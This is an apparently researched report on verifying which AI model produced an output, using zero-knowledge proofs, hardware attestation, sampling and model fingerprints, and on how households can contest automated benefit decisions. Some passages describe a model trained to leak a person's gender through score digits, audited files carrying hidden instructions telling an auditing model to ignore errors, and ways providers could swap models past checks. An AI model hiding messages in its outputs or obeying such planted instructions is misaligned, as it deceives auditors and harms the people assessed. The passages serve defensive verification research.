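- Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, the last comparison refers to prompt processing, in which a model reads many tokens at once. Writing a reply token by token normally takes more GPU time per token, so the ratio should be lower for a service that writes long replies.

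*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) attributes the speed to three design choices. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its network for each token, so FlashProve's work grows with the 17 billion active parameters instead of the full 400 billion. The prover waits until the reply is finished and then processes many tokens together. It loads the weights from ordinary memory in portions, so a single GPU is enough. The system relies on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers.

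### What FlashProve cannot yet do

A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, which may be enough for three payslips and a short question, but not for a long conversation or an appeal file. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the technical report also limits the system to mixture-of-experts models. The system hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time a proof takes could reveal something about the weights. Whoever checks a proof also needs the question and the answer, so an outside auditor would see the household's payslips, unlike in the simple income proof, where the amounts stay hidden.

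The proof covers a version of the model that uses whole numbers and always chooses the token with the highest score. Ordinary services work differently. Ticong describes a test that compared 192 replies generated by conventional floating-point software with the whole-number model's choices, and none of the replies matched at every position. The researchers only scored these replies and did not run the full cryptographic check on them.

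This result can occur without anyone swapping the model, because the two versions round differently and rounding can reverse the order of two tokens with almost the same score. If the versions had a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, independently of the others, they would produce the same 500-token reply less than 1% of the time. Replies can also differ because many services choose at random among likely tokens. An agency therefore has to use the whole-number version for the decision itself. It cannot use its usual model to stop a benefit and wait for a complaint before producing a proof.

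FlashProve also offers a looser check that accepts some tokens other than the highest-scoring one. Ticong points out that passing this check does not show how the text was generated. This is a serious weakness for benefit decisions, because changing one token could turn "eligible" into "ineligible".

A client also needs to know which tokens a proof covers. The main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, although checking the whole reply took no measurable extra time. The client must also get the model's commitment from someone trustworthy who knows which model that commitment belongs to. If the agency supplies both the commitment and the proof, the household learns only that the reply came from some model the agency chose.

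FlashProve comes with two verification programs, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Having two helps against the kind of fault that OtterSec found in Dusk's software. They agreed on every test proof, but only the Lean program has a formal guarantee. A court could use the Lean program for the few proofs in dispute. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly, so people still have to compare them. The program that produces the proofs also has no formal guarantee. A mistake there cannot make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights.

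### What a million proofs would cost

At 110 tokens a second, proving one request of 1,024 tokens takes 9.3 seconds of GPU time. The table applies the published figures to 10,000 requests (the monthly number of decisions assumed earlier for the agency) and to a million. The H100 rental price of $3 an hour is an assumption.

| | 10,000 requests | 1,000,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Proving | 26 GPU-hours | About 2,590 GPU-hours |
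| Processing the same text without proofs | 16 to 22 GPU-minutes | 27 to 37 GPU-hours |
| GPU rental for proving | $78 | $7,770 |
| Storing the proofs | 188 gigabytes | 19 terabytes |
| Checking every proof on one thread | 58 hours | 5,830 hours |

For the agency, each proof costs less than a cent in GPU rental, and a month's proofs fit on a laptop. At the same rates, a service that receives a million such requests an hour would need about 2,590 GPUs for proofs alone, compared with 27 to 37 for processing the text. Checking many proofs is more efficient when they run in parallel with one thread each, because using 24 threads on a single proof saves only four seconds.

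The GPU time per proof also depends on how long the agency is willing to wait. Proving a batch of 24 requests takes nearly four minutes. Proving one request alone takes about a minute, at 17.41 tokens a second, but uses more than six times as much GPU time per request. Neither delay would matter much for a monthly benefit.

### How FlashProve compares with other systems

The published speeds of these systems come from different models and machines, so they do not give a reliable ranking.

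| System | Model | Hardware | Reported speed | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 192 processor cores | 64 tokens in 147.7 seconds | Sanjaya and colleagues, who built a faster version |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | Not reported | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours | Anthropic |
| Attestable | A different model | One H100 | 53 to 77 tokens a second | The company itself, code unpublished |
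| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 and 24 processor cores | 110 tokens a second | Anthropic, code published |

VerInf is the closest comparison because it used the same model. FlashProve would prove 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds, over 5,000 times faster than VerInf. However, FlashProve's developers made this comparison, and a difference in hardware could explain part of the gap.

Attestable's figures are harder to judge. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and claimed to have solved a problem previously thought impossible. Attestable describes its benchmarks as alpha results. It claims to allow 16,000 tokens, far more than FlashProve, but outsiders cannot test this without the code. Anthropic's figures are also self-reported, but anyone with an H100 and about 290 gigabytes of memory can download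 the program and the weights and repeat the measurement.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September review of 20 ways to govern AI models in use, rates how close each one is to deployment. Its "requires R&D" label covers methods that lack key components and are roughly 5 to 10 years away. Before November, that label would have suited proofs for models as large as Maverick. For short requests to a whole-number model, FlashProve is now closer to the "near-term" label, which covers methods that need two or three years of integration or scaling up. For long conversations with ordinary floating-point models, "requires R&D" still fits. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting, gives a more optimistic view, describing real-time proofs for leading models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

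### Signed statements from hardware

Hardware attestation replaces the mathematical proof with a signed statement of which software was running. When the server starts, its processor hashes the software, which can include the model's weights. The verifier sends a random number so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a key traceable to the manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of a reviewed version. To connect the statement to a particular reply, the reviewed software generates its own key pair and has the processor include the public key in the signed statement. It then signs every reply with the private key.

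This adds little overhead to a reply, works with ordinary floating-point models and long requests, and can keep the data secret. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents tools for protecting both model weights and users' data in this way.

In return, everyone has to trust the manufacturer, the people who reviewed the software, and the physical security of the machine. Physical security is harder to trust when the agency runs its own servers, because the agency is the party under suspicion and has physical access to the machine. Anyone who extracts the signing key can produce valid statements about software that never ran. As with proofs, older statements stay credible after a theft if the agency logged them and published the log's latest hash beforehand.

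### Running a random sample again

An auditor who is allowed to hold the model's weights can rerun some of the requests and compare the results with the logged replies. The agency has to log all requests and replies and publish the latest hash before it learns which requests the auditor will pick.

Suppose the agency secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of its requests. If the auditor reruns 300 requests chosen at random, the chance of missing every substitution is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For the same chance of detection, the auditor needs about 300 reruns whether the log holds 100,000 requests or a million. A contractual penalty can make cheating unprofitable even with fewer checks. If the cheaper model saves one cent per request and the auditor checks 1% of requests, a penalty of more than $1 for each substitution found outweighs the saving on average.

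Random sampling is unlikely to catch a single falsified decision. If one reply in a million is false, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. The household should therefore have the right to demand a rerun of its own case.

The rerun may differ from the original even when everyone is honest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that language models can give different replies to the same question even when set to always choose the highest-scoring token. The agency must either use software that repeats its results exactly or agree with the auditor beforehand on which differences are acceptable.

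Checking only parts of each calculation takes even less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider records the intermediate values of a run and commits to them with a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks random paths through the calculation, and the provider opens only the values on those paths. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, the time to produce the evidence fell from minutes to milliseconds. The assurance is statistical, since an error outside the chosen paths can go unnoticed, and the opened values are no longer secret from the verifier.

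### Recognising a model by its scores

Before it chooses a token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Pal and colleagues use these scores as a fingerprint. Their method assumes that the model is public and that the user sends an encrypted request, which the provider can process without reading it. The check has three steps:

1. The user hides three random marker tokens at random positions in the request, with settings that prevent the markers from affecting the rest of the text.
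2. The provider runs the model on the whole request without knowing which tokens are markers.
3. The user compares the scores at the markers with reference scores that a trusted party computed in advance.

The researchers tested this on seven models with up to eight billion parameters. When the same model ran under different conditions, the total difference in scores never exceeded 10.9. The smallest difference for an altered model was 471, after one more training step on a single example. Storing the weights with fewer digits, a common way to save money, changed the scores by at least 3,499. The researchers recommend treating a difference above 15 to 20 as evidence of a different model.

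The check establishes which model processed the markers, but not that the provider processed every token of the request. If three of a request's 100 tokens are markers, a provider that skipped one token at random would pass 97% of the time. Skipping one token would save almost no computing, and the provider could not choose which token to skip because it cannot read the request. The larger drawback is that processing encrypted requests is slow, so the method makes sense mainly where users need to keep their requests secret anyway. A provider with secret weights cannot use the method as designed.

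### Choosing a method

| Method | Suitable volume | What stays secret | Delay | Whom or what to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | Disputed cases, or all cases at moderate volume | The weights | A minute or more | The verification software and the published commitment |
| Hardware attestation | Every request | The weights and the request | Almost none | The manufacturer, the reviewers and the machine's physical security |
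| Rerunning a sample | Any volume | Nothing the auditor needs for the rerun | None for the decision, since checks come later | The auditor |
| Fingerprint | Every encrypted request | The request | Depends on the encryption | Whoever computed the reference scores |

The choice of method depends most on what the opponent wants. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model to save money has to do so often, so random reruns will probably expose it. An official who wants to harm one household needs to falsify only one reply, so the evidence has to cover that reply. A proof is strongest here because it does not depend on hardware the official controls. No single method is enough against a government that runs the model itself. Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

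The benefits agency again needs the least computation if a model only reads the payslips and fixed rules make the decision, because a small proof can then cover the calculation. The household can check the amounts the model read against its own payslips. This is more useful to it than a proof that a particular model produced those amounts, which wouldn't show whether they are correct.

### What the proof leaves out when a model acts

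In an AI agent, the model writes a request to a tool, a program carries it out, and the result goes into the model's next prompt. A proof of inference covers only the model's step from prompt to reply.

Suppose an agent handles the household's case. It asks the payroll service for records, receives three, and writes an order to stop the benefit. A proof can show that the committed model writes this order when its prompt contains those three records, but not that the payroll service sent them. The program between the payroll service and the model may have duplicated a record or changed an amount, just as Dai and colleagues changed the result of a software test before the model saw it. A signature from the payroll service would prove a record's origin but would not reveal the duplicate.

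The proof also doesn't cover other runs. An official could try ten versions of the instructions and keep the one that leads the model to stop the benefit, so the agency has to commit to the instructions beforehand and log every run.

The order also has to reach the payment system, which may reject it, carry it out twice or apply it to the wrong account. A proof that the model wrote "stop payment" is equally valid in each case, so an investigator also needs the payment system's log.

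Long tasks require more storage and GPU time even for the part the proofs cover. An agent that calls its model 30 times, with 1,024 tokens per call, needs 30 proofs, which take up 563 megabytes and nearly five minutes of GPU time. Many agents also exceed the 1,024-token limit in a single call, because each prompt repeats the earlier tool results. FlashProve in its present form is therefore better suited to proving single, short judgements, such as reading one payslip, than an agent's whole run.

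## Judging what the evidence establishes together

An examiner reviewing the household's dispute may have an intact log, a validator's confirmation that the decision follows the coded rule, and a proof that the approved program produced it. The examiner still has to find out whether the household should have lost its benefit.

### Listing the rival explanations

The examiner can start by listing every way the decision could be wrong, preferably before opening the evidence. For each possible error, they then ask whether the evidence would look any different if that error had occurred. A proof about three pay records verifies equally well whether the third record is real or a duplicate, so a valid proof is no reason to stop suspecting a duplicate. The examiner crosses out the errors that the evidence excludes and, for each one left, names a person or document that could settle it.

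| Explanation | Does the log exclude it? | Does the validator? | Does the proof? | What else could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the record | Yes, up to the last published hash | No | Only for the committed inputs | Copies held by others |
| An unapproved model or program decided | No, it holds only the version that the system reported | No | Yes, if the commitment belongs to the approved version | Hardware attestation |
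| The system misapplied the rule | No | Yes, for the rule as coded | Yes, for the rule in the circuit | Recalculation by hand |
| An input was false | No | Only if the error breaks a coded rule, such as a ban on duplicates | No | Payslips, bank statements, the payroll service |
| The coded rule is contrary to law | No | No | No | A lawyer or a court |

The examiner also has to compare the proof's public values with the order in the payment system's log.

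### What three clean results are worth

The effect is easier to see with numbers. The starting probabilities below are invented, and they assume that at most one thing went wrong.

| Explanation | Before any evidence | Log, validator and proof all pass | Payroll service's list also matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision correct | 60% | 75% | 88.2% |
| Unapproved model | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered record | 5% | 0% | 0% |
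| Rule misapplied | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| False input | 15% | 18.75% | 4.4% |
| Coded rule contrary to law | 5% | 6.25% | 7.4% |

If the three tools are perfect, the examiner can rule out the three faults in the process. Those faults had a combined probability of 20%, so the examiner divides each remaining probability by 0.8 so that they again total 100%.

The chance that the process was faulty has fallen from 20% to zero, but the chance that the result is wrong has only fallen from 40% to 25%. The tools cannot detect false inputs or unlawful rules, so ruling out a faulty process makes both more likely.

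Better tools would hardly change this. Real tools can miss a fault, for instance if a proof is forged or a rule is mistranslated. If they missed one in ten process faults, the probability that the decision is correct would be 73% instead of 75%.

Checking the input helps much more. In the last column, the examiner compares the agency's pay records with the payroll service's own list, and the two match. If this comparison catches four out of five false inputs and never raises a false alarm, the match raises the probability that the decision is correct by 13 percentage points, to 88%. That increase is almost as large as the one from the other three tools together.

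The result also depends on the probabilities the examiner starts with. People who know that their income is below the limit are more likely to object, so false inputs are probably more common in disputed cases than in the agency's decisions as a whole. If the examiner starts with a 30% chance that an input is false and a 45% chance that the decision is correct, the same three clean results raise the chance of a correct decision to only 56%.

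### A signature shows where data came from

The agency could accept only signed records to reduce the doubt about inputs, but the issuer of a signed record may still have made a mistake or lied. According to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a specification for signed digital statements, being able to verify a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein".

In the household's case, both copies of the pay record would carry the same valid signature. A program could detect the duplicate only if someone had written it to check for repeats.

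Much of the data in a benefits case has no signature. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, does not sign the data it carries. The bank and the customer's browser share the keys for a session, so a customer who knows them could forge a bank statement and encrypt it as convincingly as the bank would.

Several methods fix this without any change at the bank. In one, DECO, the household and a second party set up the connection to the bank together, so neither has the whole session key. The household requests its statement and commits to the encrypted reply. It can then prove a single fact in zero knowledge, such as that the benefit did not arrive in May. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a version with a notary, who helps run the connection without seeing its contents and signs a commitment to the transcript. The household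 can later reveal selected parts of the transcript. Everyone has to trust the notary not to combine its part of the key with the household's.

Protected hardware can also fetch the data. According to the survey, this is the only practical solution at present for large computations on private data. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues built such a system in *πCreds* (2026). Inside the hardware, a program logs in to a person's accounts and a language model answers a fixed question about the data. The hardware then signs the answer together with the question and the sources. In one example, the model reads bank transactions and emails and concludes that someone has had stable employment for over a year. For the household, such a system would have found one payment of 1,000 from employer A each month.

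A hardware attestation about a server does not by itself show that the server was the endpoint of a particular web session. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) addresses this by including in the attestation a hash of the public key share that the server creates for that session.

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which started in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from the UK research agency ARIA, wants to test whether it can combine such source attestations into proofs about the physical world. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a supplier whose software agent has to convince a buyer that the supplier's carbon footprint is low without revealing its records. Even if this works, an attestation can show only that a figure came from a certain meter or database, so somebody still has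 to check that the meter measures the whole factory.

### Genuine data can still mislead

Breckenridge and colleagues state that their system's guarantees do not ensure that the resulting claim is true, and they measured how inaccurate a claim can be despite those guarantees. They had a small language model rate people's knowledge of electronics from 0 to 10 on the basis of 20 Amazon purchases. Because no true value exists, they used the scores of three leading models as a reference. Without manipulation, the small model was off by 0.45 points on average. An attacker who could only add real purchases to the history raised the average error to 1.24 points with $20 and to 1.75 points with $100. Every record was genuine, and every rating would have come with a valid signature. The researchers chose the added purchases with a simple search, so a determined attacker could probably raise the error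 further.

Errors also occur without an attacker. In the same study, the best small model guessed people's income from their purchases and was off by an average of 1.63 brackets on a six-bracket scale. Breckenridge and colleagues consider a language model a poor choice for facts that ordinary code can compute, such as whether someone bought a certain item. The sum of three pay records is also such a fact.

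### A provable statement and a meaningful one

A zk-SNARK can prove that a particular program ran on particular data. The household cares more about whether the assessment was fair, and nobody can express that in equations without first defining "fair". An agency could define it as wrongly stopping benefits equally often for couples with one job and couples with two. Researchers have built systems that prove such measures without revealing the model or the data. The agency would still need to know which benefits it had stopped wrongly, and people could reject its definition.

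Some checks depend on a judgement that no program can supply. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) examines whether someone can verify the outcome of such a check without seeing the data. Its examples include a physician assessing an employee's medical records and a laboratory testing a secret molecule. The paper proves that no method works for every such check, even if the verifier is allowed much more time than the check itself takes.

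Suppose a company claims to have a molecule that passes a long series of tests. A dishonest company could pick any molecule, pretend that it passed, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest one. The buyer can expose the pretence only by having the laboratory test that molecule, which requires the buyer to know its structure. A buyer who can catch a cheat therefore also learns an honest company's secret. The formal proof assumes random, independent test results, so a private method may still exist for a particular real test.

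The obstacle disappears if the laboratory or the physician signs each answer. The prover can then show in zero knowledge that it holds signed answers that support its claim, but the verifier has to trust the signer to give genuine answers and keep the key safe. At the benefits agency, an official who judges whether seasonal work counts as regular income could sign that judgement. The agency could then prove to an auditor that the judgement exists and supports the decision, without revealing the household's file, but the proof would not show whether the official judged well.

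### Letting a language model be the witness

In Agentic Witnessing, Rowstron has a language model in protected hardware judge the evidence. The verifier, who wants an answer, uses its own AI system to break a broad question into smaller ones. The auditing model reads the owner's files and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The owner hashes every file before the audit, so it cannot swap one later. The owner can also limit a session to 40 questions. Each answer conveys at most two bits, so the verifier then learns at most 80 bits, too few to reconstruct a 256-bit key.

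This method would suit a question such as "Did the agency count any month's pay twice?" The model could find the two identical records and return "true" without anyone outside the agency seeing the household's finances.

Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science papers whose code is public, and treated the code as secret. For each paper, the system answered five questions:

- Does the code implement what the paper describes?
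- Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code?
- Is the code complete and tested?
- Is it of production or prototype quality?
- Does it implement its cryptography correctly?

Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. For the first two questions, 37 of the 42 answers were "yes". Rowstron checked the other five, and they seemed right. For instance, the code for one paper lacked the operating system changes the paper described. As a control, Rowstron repeated the audits with a wrong paper chosen at random, and all 42 answers to these questions were "no".

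The other three questions concern only the code, which was the same in both rounds, yet 18 of the 63 answers to them (29%) changed. Rowstron describes this as less than 20% of the answers, which is true only if all 105 answers are counted. On the cryptography question, five answers switched between "yes" and "no". Rowstron concludes that these cases were close to the borderline and advises people to read the full verdict instead of the single word.

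In a further check, answers from a coding tool with full access to the papers and code matched all 42 original answers to the first two questions but differed from 11 of the others. In one case, the auditing model had labelled the code complete and tested, while the coding tool reported that the source files were empty shells. Both belong to the same family of models, so they may make the same mistakes, which this comparison cannot reveal.

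These results suggest that the method works for questions with a clear answer in the files. The question "Was this assessment fair?" resembles those whose answers changed, so a household that lost its benefit because of such an answer could reasonably ask for the method to be run again.

### Whom the household would have to trust instead

Agentic Witnessing replaces trust in the agency's account with trust in other things, including the hardware, which Rowstron's tests only emulated. Even with real hardware, attestation shows which software is running but not that it is free of flaws or backdoors, as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out.

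The second is the model and its provider. In the tests, the model ran on Google's servers, so the provider could see any parts of the files the auditor sent it. Running a smaller model inside the hardware avoids this, but Rowstron expects it to give weaker answers.

A model's supplier could also hide information in its answers. Breckenridge and colleagues trained a model to reveal a person's gender through the last digit of a score. When the model could give any score, an observer could guess the gender correctly 97 to 100% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This fell to 55 to 65% when each score had to stay within five points of an honest one on a 100-point scale. Short answers from a fixed list are therefore safer than free text.

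The owner of the files can also cheat by hiding instructions for the model in them, such as an order to ignore errors. Rowstron concedes that this could produce an incorrect result of "true". He relies on the signed transcript to preserve evidence of the trick, but the owner normally keeps the transcript, so the verifier would need a reason to demand it and a way to enforce the demand.

The audited files may differ from those in use, just as an approved model may differ from the one in use. When Breckenridge and colleagues' system audits software, users therefore check that the code's hash in the signed result matches the hash that the running service's hardware reports.

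### Why evidence about the process still matters

Logs, validators and proofs are still useful because they cover the part of the decision that the household cannot check. The household knows what it earns and has the payslips to show it, but it has no access to the agency's software.

Evidence about the process also helps both sides decide where to look for an error. In the example with invented probabilities, false inputs accounted for 37.5% of wrong decisions before the tools were used and 75% afterwards. The household's adviser can skip checking the software, ask the agency to open its commitment to the pay records, and show that one of the three entries is a duplicate.

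Proofs can also expose favouritism. Suppose an official wants to keep paying an acquaintance whose income of 2,300 is over the limit. If every payment needs a proof that the recipient's income is within the same published limit, the official cannot produce one for the acquaintance, and an auditor who compares payments with proofs will find the payment that lacks one. The official could instead enter a lower income, but this leaves a false record that someone can compare with payslips.

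Because outsiders can check a proof without trusting the agency, an honest agency can also use one to refute a false accusation of tampering.

### Does a valid proof make a wrong decision more convincing?

Critics may object that people will read "mathematically proven" as "correct". A caseworker who sees a valid proof in the file might not check the payslips, and the household might give up contesting the decision. Courts' trust in computer records raises a similar worry.

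The most direct test so far is a finance study, *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), in which 520 people in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much an adviser should invest for them. One group read that the adviser's software had been formally proven to work correctly, using mathematicians' methods. Others read about software with a certificate, software with no quality check, or a certified human.

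| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Felt understanding (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no check | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Software, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Software, formally proven | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The study did not find that the proof raised trust. People invested somewhat more with the proven software than with the unchecked software, but neither of the two tests found a significant difference between the three software groups. Participants felt they understood the proven software better, although they had read only a short description of it. The investment's result affected trust far more than the proof did. Participants who were then told that the investment had made money trusted the software much more than those told it had lost money,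 even though the text also pointed to market conditions.

This is some evidence against the objection, but the money was imaginary and the participants were choosing an adviser, not reviewing a decision. Tausch and colleagues also cite early studies of online shopping that support the critics. Customers often relied too much on security seals and misread them. One seal covered only a shop's business and security practices, but it led customers to expect better products. Someone makes the same mistake if they take a proof that the calculation was done correctly as proof that the income figure was correct.

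*UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), a small study of an AI tool, also found that features that let users look up sources and compare answers raised their trust. Because users could check the answers this way, the extra trust may have been justified. A proof of the household's sum does not let its reader inspect the pay records in a similar way.

No participant in these studies saw a valid proof of a wrong decision, so the objection is plausible but untested. A benefits agency could test it cheaply by giving caseworkers the household's file, including a valid proof for only half of them, and counting how many in each group notice the duplicate. Until someone does this, the agency should list the pay records next to any mention of a proof in its letters.

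## What contesting a decision requires beyond a record

Suppose the agency writes to the household: "Your benefit has ended because your income exceeds the limit. You can download a cryptographic proof of this decision." The proof is valid, but the household can do little with it. To get the benefit back, the household has to learn of the decision, understand the reason, see the facts the agency used, have an argument the law recognises, and reach someone who can change the outcome, all before the deadline.

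| Requirement | What the log supplies | What the rule check supplies | What the proof supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The date the agency sent the letter | Whether a coded rule required a letter | Nothing | Whether the household received and read it |
| Intelligible reasons | The amounts and the rule version | The provision that decided the case | Nothing a layperson can read | An explanation in plain language |
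| Facts used | The three pay records | Which facts mattered under the rule | Assurance that the result follows from the committed records | Permission to see them |
| Grounds of challenge | Material for an argument | A verdict on each ground that somebody has coded | Grounds for objecting if it fails | Grounds such as hardship or an unlawful limit |
| A reviewer with power | A record to review | A second reading of the coded rule | A check on the agency's account | Authority and independence |
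| Time | The dates of each step | Whether the agency met coded deadlines | Nothing | A deadline the household can realistically meet |

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five ways a challenge can fail. A person may get no reason, get a reason they cannot check, have evidence but nowhere to take it, face an appeal body without clear criteria, or win and see nothing corrected, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves it in the file.

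### Notice and reasons

The agency's letter gives a reason that the household can only deny. A better letter would list what the agency counted: "1,000 from employer A, 600 from employer B and 1,000 from employer A, a total of 2,600. The limit is 2,000." The household could quickly see that the payment from employer A was counted twice, without a lawyer or any knowledge of cryptography. The agency's software could write this letter automatically, because the log already holds these amounts and the validator can identify the income rule.

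### What EU law counts as an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It permits them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law has to provide suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will normally rely on such a law, so the household has to look in that law for how to appeal.

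The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The main ruling on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her suggested very good credit. In 2019 an Austrian court found that she was entitled to a proper explanation, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the court's decision because they thought Dun & Bradstreet had told her enough.

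The Vienna court that heard her next challenge appointed an expert, who listed what the company should disclose:

- her personal data that went into the score
- the formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

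The Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the score it had sent her.

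By the same reasoning, a zero-knowledge proof is not an explanation, since it is even harder to read than a formula. The letter with the three amounts comes much closer to being one. But a proof can support an explanation. The Austrian customer had reason to doubt Dun & Bradstreet's account because it contradicted the refusal. If the company had committed to its program and her data beforehand, it could have proved that the program produced the score in its explanation.

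The company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's and the person's interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

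Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to have the organisation that uses a high-risk system explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including benefits, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It can apply when an official makes the final decision on the basis of the system's output, a case that Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and it does not entitle anyone to a different decision. The Act's main duties for these systems start in December 2027.

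### Credit decisions in the United States

Under US credit law, chiefly the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses a loan must give specific reasons, such as a high debt-to-income ratio, and the applicant can dispute errors in the credit file. Stewart, writing in March 2026, calls this one of the most developed explanation regimes in the world but finds that it gives applicants no way to confirm that the lender calculated the ratio correctly or to test whether removing a disputed debt would have changed the decision.

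If the household had applied for a loan in the United States and its credit file had listed the same debt twice, it could have had the file corrected and still not known whether the duplicate caused the refusal. People have a firmer legal basis for challenging government decisions. Bellovin points out in *Contestability* that the US Constitution or a statute often requires that they be able to do so.

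### Does access to evidence decide cases?

An explanation gives the agency's reason for stopping the benefit, but to contest the decision, the household has to show that it was wrong. Dignum, Michael and colleagues also stress in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* that an explanation is not enough to contest a decision.

Stewart examined 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. In the 120 that had ended, people with at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those without access succeeded in one of 11. Among people with access, between 92 and 94% succeeded whether the explanation they received was detailed, partial or missing. All four people who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

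These figures cannot show that access causes success. Stewart writes that the gap is almost certainly due to selection, for instance because lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove. The study's method probably widens the gap further. Its regulator cases came from consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings, most of which count as successes under the study's definition. In borderline cases, Stewart also recorded "partial access" if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so well-prepared claimants were more likely to receive that label. One person did all the coding, and the number of completed cases without access is 11 in one table and 13 in another.

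The study is more useful for its account of how people use evidence. They verify the inputs, compare their treatment with that of others, or test how the system responds to different inputs. The household only has to verify three pay records. In a US case against iTutorGroup, the regulator had to compare results from many applicants to show that hiring software rejected people over 55, a pattern no applicant could have found from her own file alone. The company settled for $365,000.

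A person contesting a decision needs a legal basis as well as evidence. In six cases against online platforms, the claimants had full access to evidence about the algorithms but lost because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from many claims about content their users post.

### What zero knowledge hides from an appellant

A zero-knowledge proof may hide the information an appellant needs. In the household's case, the agency can open the commitment, because the pay records belong to the household. If the agency instead answers a complaint with "the proof is valid and the rest is confidential", it is using a privacy tool to avoid scrutiny.

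Some appeals involve confidential information. A household might need other people's records to show unequal treatment, or want to challenge a fraud score whose criteria the agency keeps secret. In such cases, the agency can disclose selected facts to a court, much as the Court of Justice requires for trade secrets.

The agency has to prepare for this when it logs the data. It commits to each field of each pay record separately, using a new random value each time, and combines the commitments in a Merkle tree. If the household appeals, the agency can open the employer, pay period and reference number in entries 1 and 3. The court recomputes these commitments, checks them against the published root, and sees the same reference number twice. The amounts and all other households' records stay hidden.

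The agency should not be the only one to choose which fields to open, because it could open entry 1 and leave entry 3 closed. The court therefore needs a list of every entry used in the decision, and the household needs the right to request particular ones.

If only the judge sees a secret rule, nobody on the household's side can point out a mistake in it. EU law on trade secrets offers a model. In lawsuits about the misuse of such secrets, a court can restrict who sees the documents, but it must give access to at least one person from each party and to the parties' lawyers or other representatives. A court hearing a benefits appeal could likewise let the household's lawyer and an expert see the rule under a duty of confidentiality.

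### A second proof with the correct income

The agency can also prove what its system would have decided with the correct income. After the household sends in its payslips, the agency removes entry 3 and commits to the corrected set of records. It then proves two statements:

- The corrected set contains the same records as the original commitment, except for entry 3.
- The program the agency committed to before the dispute returns "eligible" for the corrected set.

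The first statement prevents the agency from changing anything else. For the income rule, the prover uses the original proof's binary method to show that 2,000 − 1,600 = 400 is not negative. Together with the original proof, this shows that the duplicate made the difference between keeping and losing the benefit.

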